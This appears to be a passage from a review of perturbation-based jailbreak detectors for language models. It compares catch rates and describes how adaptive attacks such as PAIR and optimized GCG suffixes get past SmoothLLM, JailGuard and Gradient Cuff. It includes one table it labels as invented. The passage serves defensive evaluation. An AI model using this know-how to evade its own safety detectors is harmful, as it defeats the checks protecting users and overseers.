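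Zhang and colleagues adapted 200 attacks to JailGuard's targeted alterations, which edit some sentences more heavily than others. The catch rate fell from 90% to 84% for targeted replacement and from 84% to 82.5% for targeted insertion. It also fell by 1.5 to 2 points for two random alterations that don't select sentences, so the adaptation caused only part of the decline. The test was narrow because Zhang and colleagues designed the attacks only to mislead the choice of sentences. They didn't try to keep the model's responses consistent across copies, which would have lowered the detection score.

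Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against each defended model. The next table compares the resulting success rates with those for attacks prepared on undefended models.

| Defence | Vicuna, fixed | Vicuna, adaptive | GPT-3.5, fixed | GPT-3.5, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | 6% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% | 60% | 34% | 40% |
| SemanticSmooth | 22% | 28% | 24% | 22% |
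| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% | 22% | 12% | 16% |

Adapting the attack helped only slightly, and not at all against SemanticSmooth on GPT-3.5. Every figure is a multiple of two, which suggests 50 prompts per test, so a two-point difference may be a single prompt. Erase-and-check let through fewer adaptive attacks than Disrupt-and-Rectify on both models, but did far more damage to benign instructions.

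PAIR was the only adaptive attack in that comparison, and it can get past a perturbation-based detector much more often than it did there. When Hu and colleagues let PAIR keep rewriting its prompts until they got past Gradient Cuff, the catch rate on Vicuna fell by almost half.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the most demanding test of SmoothLLM. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and the defence, and optimized 20-token suffixes for 50 harmful requests. With a perplexity filter, the models refused none of the attacks. With SmoothLLM, Vicuna refused 62%, Llama 2 refused 68% and Llama 3 refused 64%.

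Between 32% and 38% of the attacks on SmoothLLM succeeded, whereas ordinary GCG attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time in Robey and colleagues' best settings. The two studies may have configured SmoothLLM differently, but the gap suggests that the earlier "no stronger" result came from a weak test.

Chen and colleagues warn that even their figures are probably too favourable to the defence. SmoothLLM's random edits give the attacker a noisy signal about which changes help, so the search can miss a suffix that would work. The refusal rates they report are therefore upper limits on SmoothLLM's refusal rate against the best possible attack.

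Mathematical proofs can set a lower limit on how many changed tokens a detector withstands. For a related defence that replaces whole tokens at random, Chen and colleagues proved that a safety detector built on Llama 3 withstands about 6.4 changed tokens on average in their suffix setting, far fewer than the 20 the attacks used. It is unknown how well such a detector would do against the best 20-token suffix.

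### Do mixed and random edits solve the problem?

If character edits stop GCG and word edits stop PAIR, a defender can use both, as Disrupt-and-Rectify does. If the edits are random, an attacker can't prepare for a particular set. If neither kind stops a fluent attack, the detector can paraphrase or summarize the prompt, which may remove the fiction surrounding a harmful request.

JailGuard provides some evidence that mixing alterations helps. Zhang and colleagues tuned its default mixture on their data, then compared it with three mixtures that were partly or entirely random. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and catch rates.

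| Mixture | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned alterations and proportions | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| Tuned alterations, random proportions | 85.0% | 18.4% |
| Random alterations, tuned proportions | 83.9% | 24.0% |
| Random choice from all text alterations | 83.5% | 18.5% |

Tuning the mix of edits hardly changed JailGuard's catch rate and mainly reduced false alarms on benign prompts. Mixing several kinds of edit seems to catch most of these attacks even when nobody has matched the edits to the attack families. This is evidence against the idea that JailGuard's catch rate comes from fitting its mix to the attacks in its data.

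Random edits make an attack harder to optimize, but they don't stop a prompt that still works after almost any edit. Paraphrasing stops more attacks, but a paraphrase that preserves a legitimate request will also preserve a request whose harm lies in its meaning. SemanticSmooth's results in the audit show this limitation.

All the mixtures in the table were also tested against the same twelve kinds of attack, with a threshold chosen partly from those kinds. Zhang and colleagues tuned JailGuard on a random 70% of their data, which almost certainly included every large family. Even a test on only the remaining 30% would mainly have shown how JailGuard handles new prompts from familiar families. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its performance may not carry over to unseen attacks.

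### Holding out a whole family

An operator can measure which attacks get past the threshold by leaving one attack family out of every tuning decision. They choose the alterations, perturbation strength, number of copies, voting rule and threshold using benign prompts and the other families. They then freeze the settings, measure the catch rate on the family they left out, and repeat the process for each family. They measure the false-positive rate on benign prompts that weren't used for tuning.

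These invented results show what such a test could reveal.

| Family | Catch rate when included in tuning | Catch rate when held out | AUROC when held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes | 96% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Role-play templates | 88% | 61% | 0.93 |
| Persuasive requests | 34% | 30% | 0.58 |

The detector reliably catches suffix attacks, whether or not it was tuned on them. Its catch rate for template attacks is high only when the tuning data includes templates. When templates are held out, their AUROC is still high, meaning most of them score higher than most benign prompts, so a lower threshold would catch many of the missed attacks if the false-positive budget allowed it. For persuasive requests, the catch rate is low even when the detector is tuned on them, and the AUROC is close to chance, so more examples wouldn't help much and the operator needs a different kind of score.

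If a detector's threshold comes only from a false-positive budget, as Gradient Cuff's does, holding out an attack family tests the other settings, such as the alterations and their strength, which developers often choose by looking at catch rates. Ji and colleagues came close to such a test when they tried SemanticSmooth on AutoDAN, an attack that was not in SemanticSmooth's training data.

The operator has to decide which attacks count as separate families. PAIR and TAP both refine a request repeatedly, and GPTFuzz starts from human-written templates. Tuning on PAIR and testing on TAP, or tuning on templates and testing on GPTFuzz, would make the detector look better prepared for new attacks than it is, so the operator should hold out related methods together.

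Each family also needs about 100 successful attacks to estimate its catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. DeepInception's two are too few to give a useful estimate. A held-out family is still a fixed set of prompts, so its catch rate may be much higher than the rate against an attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt until it gets past the detector.
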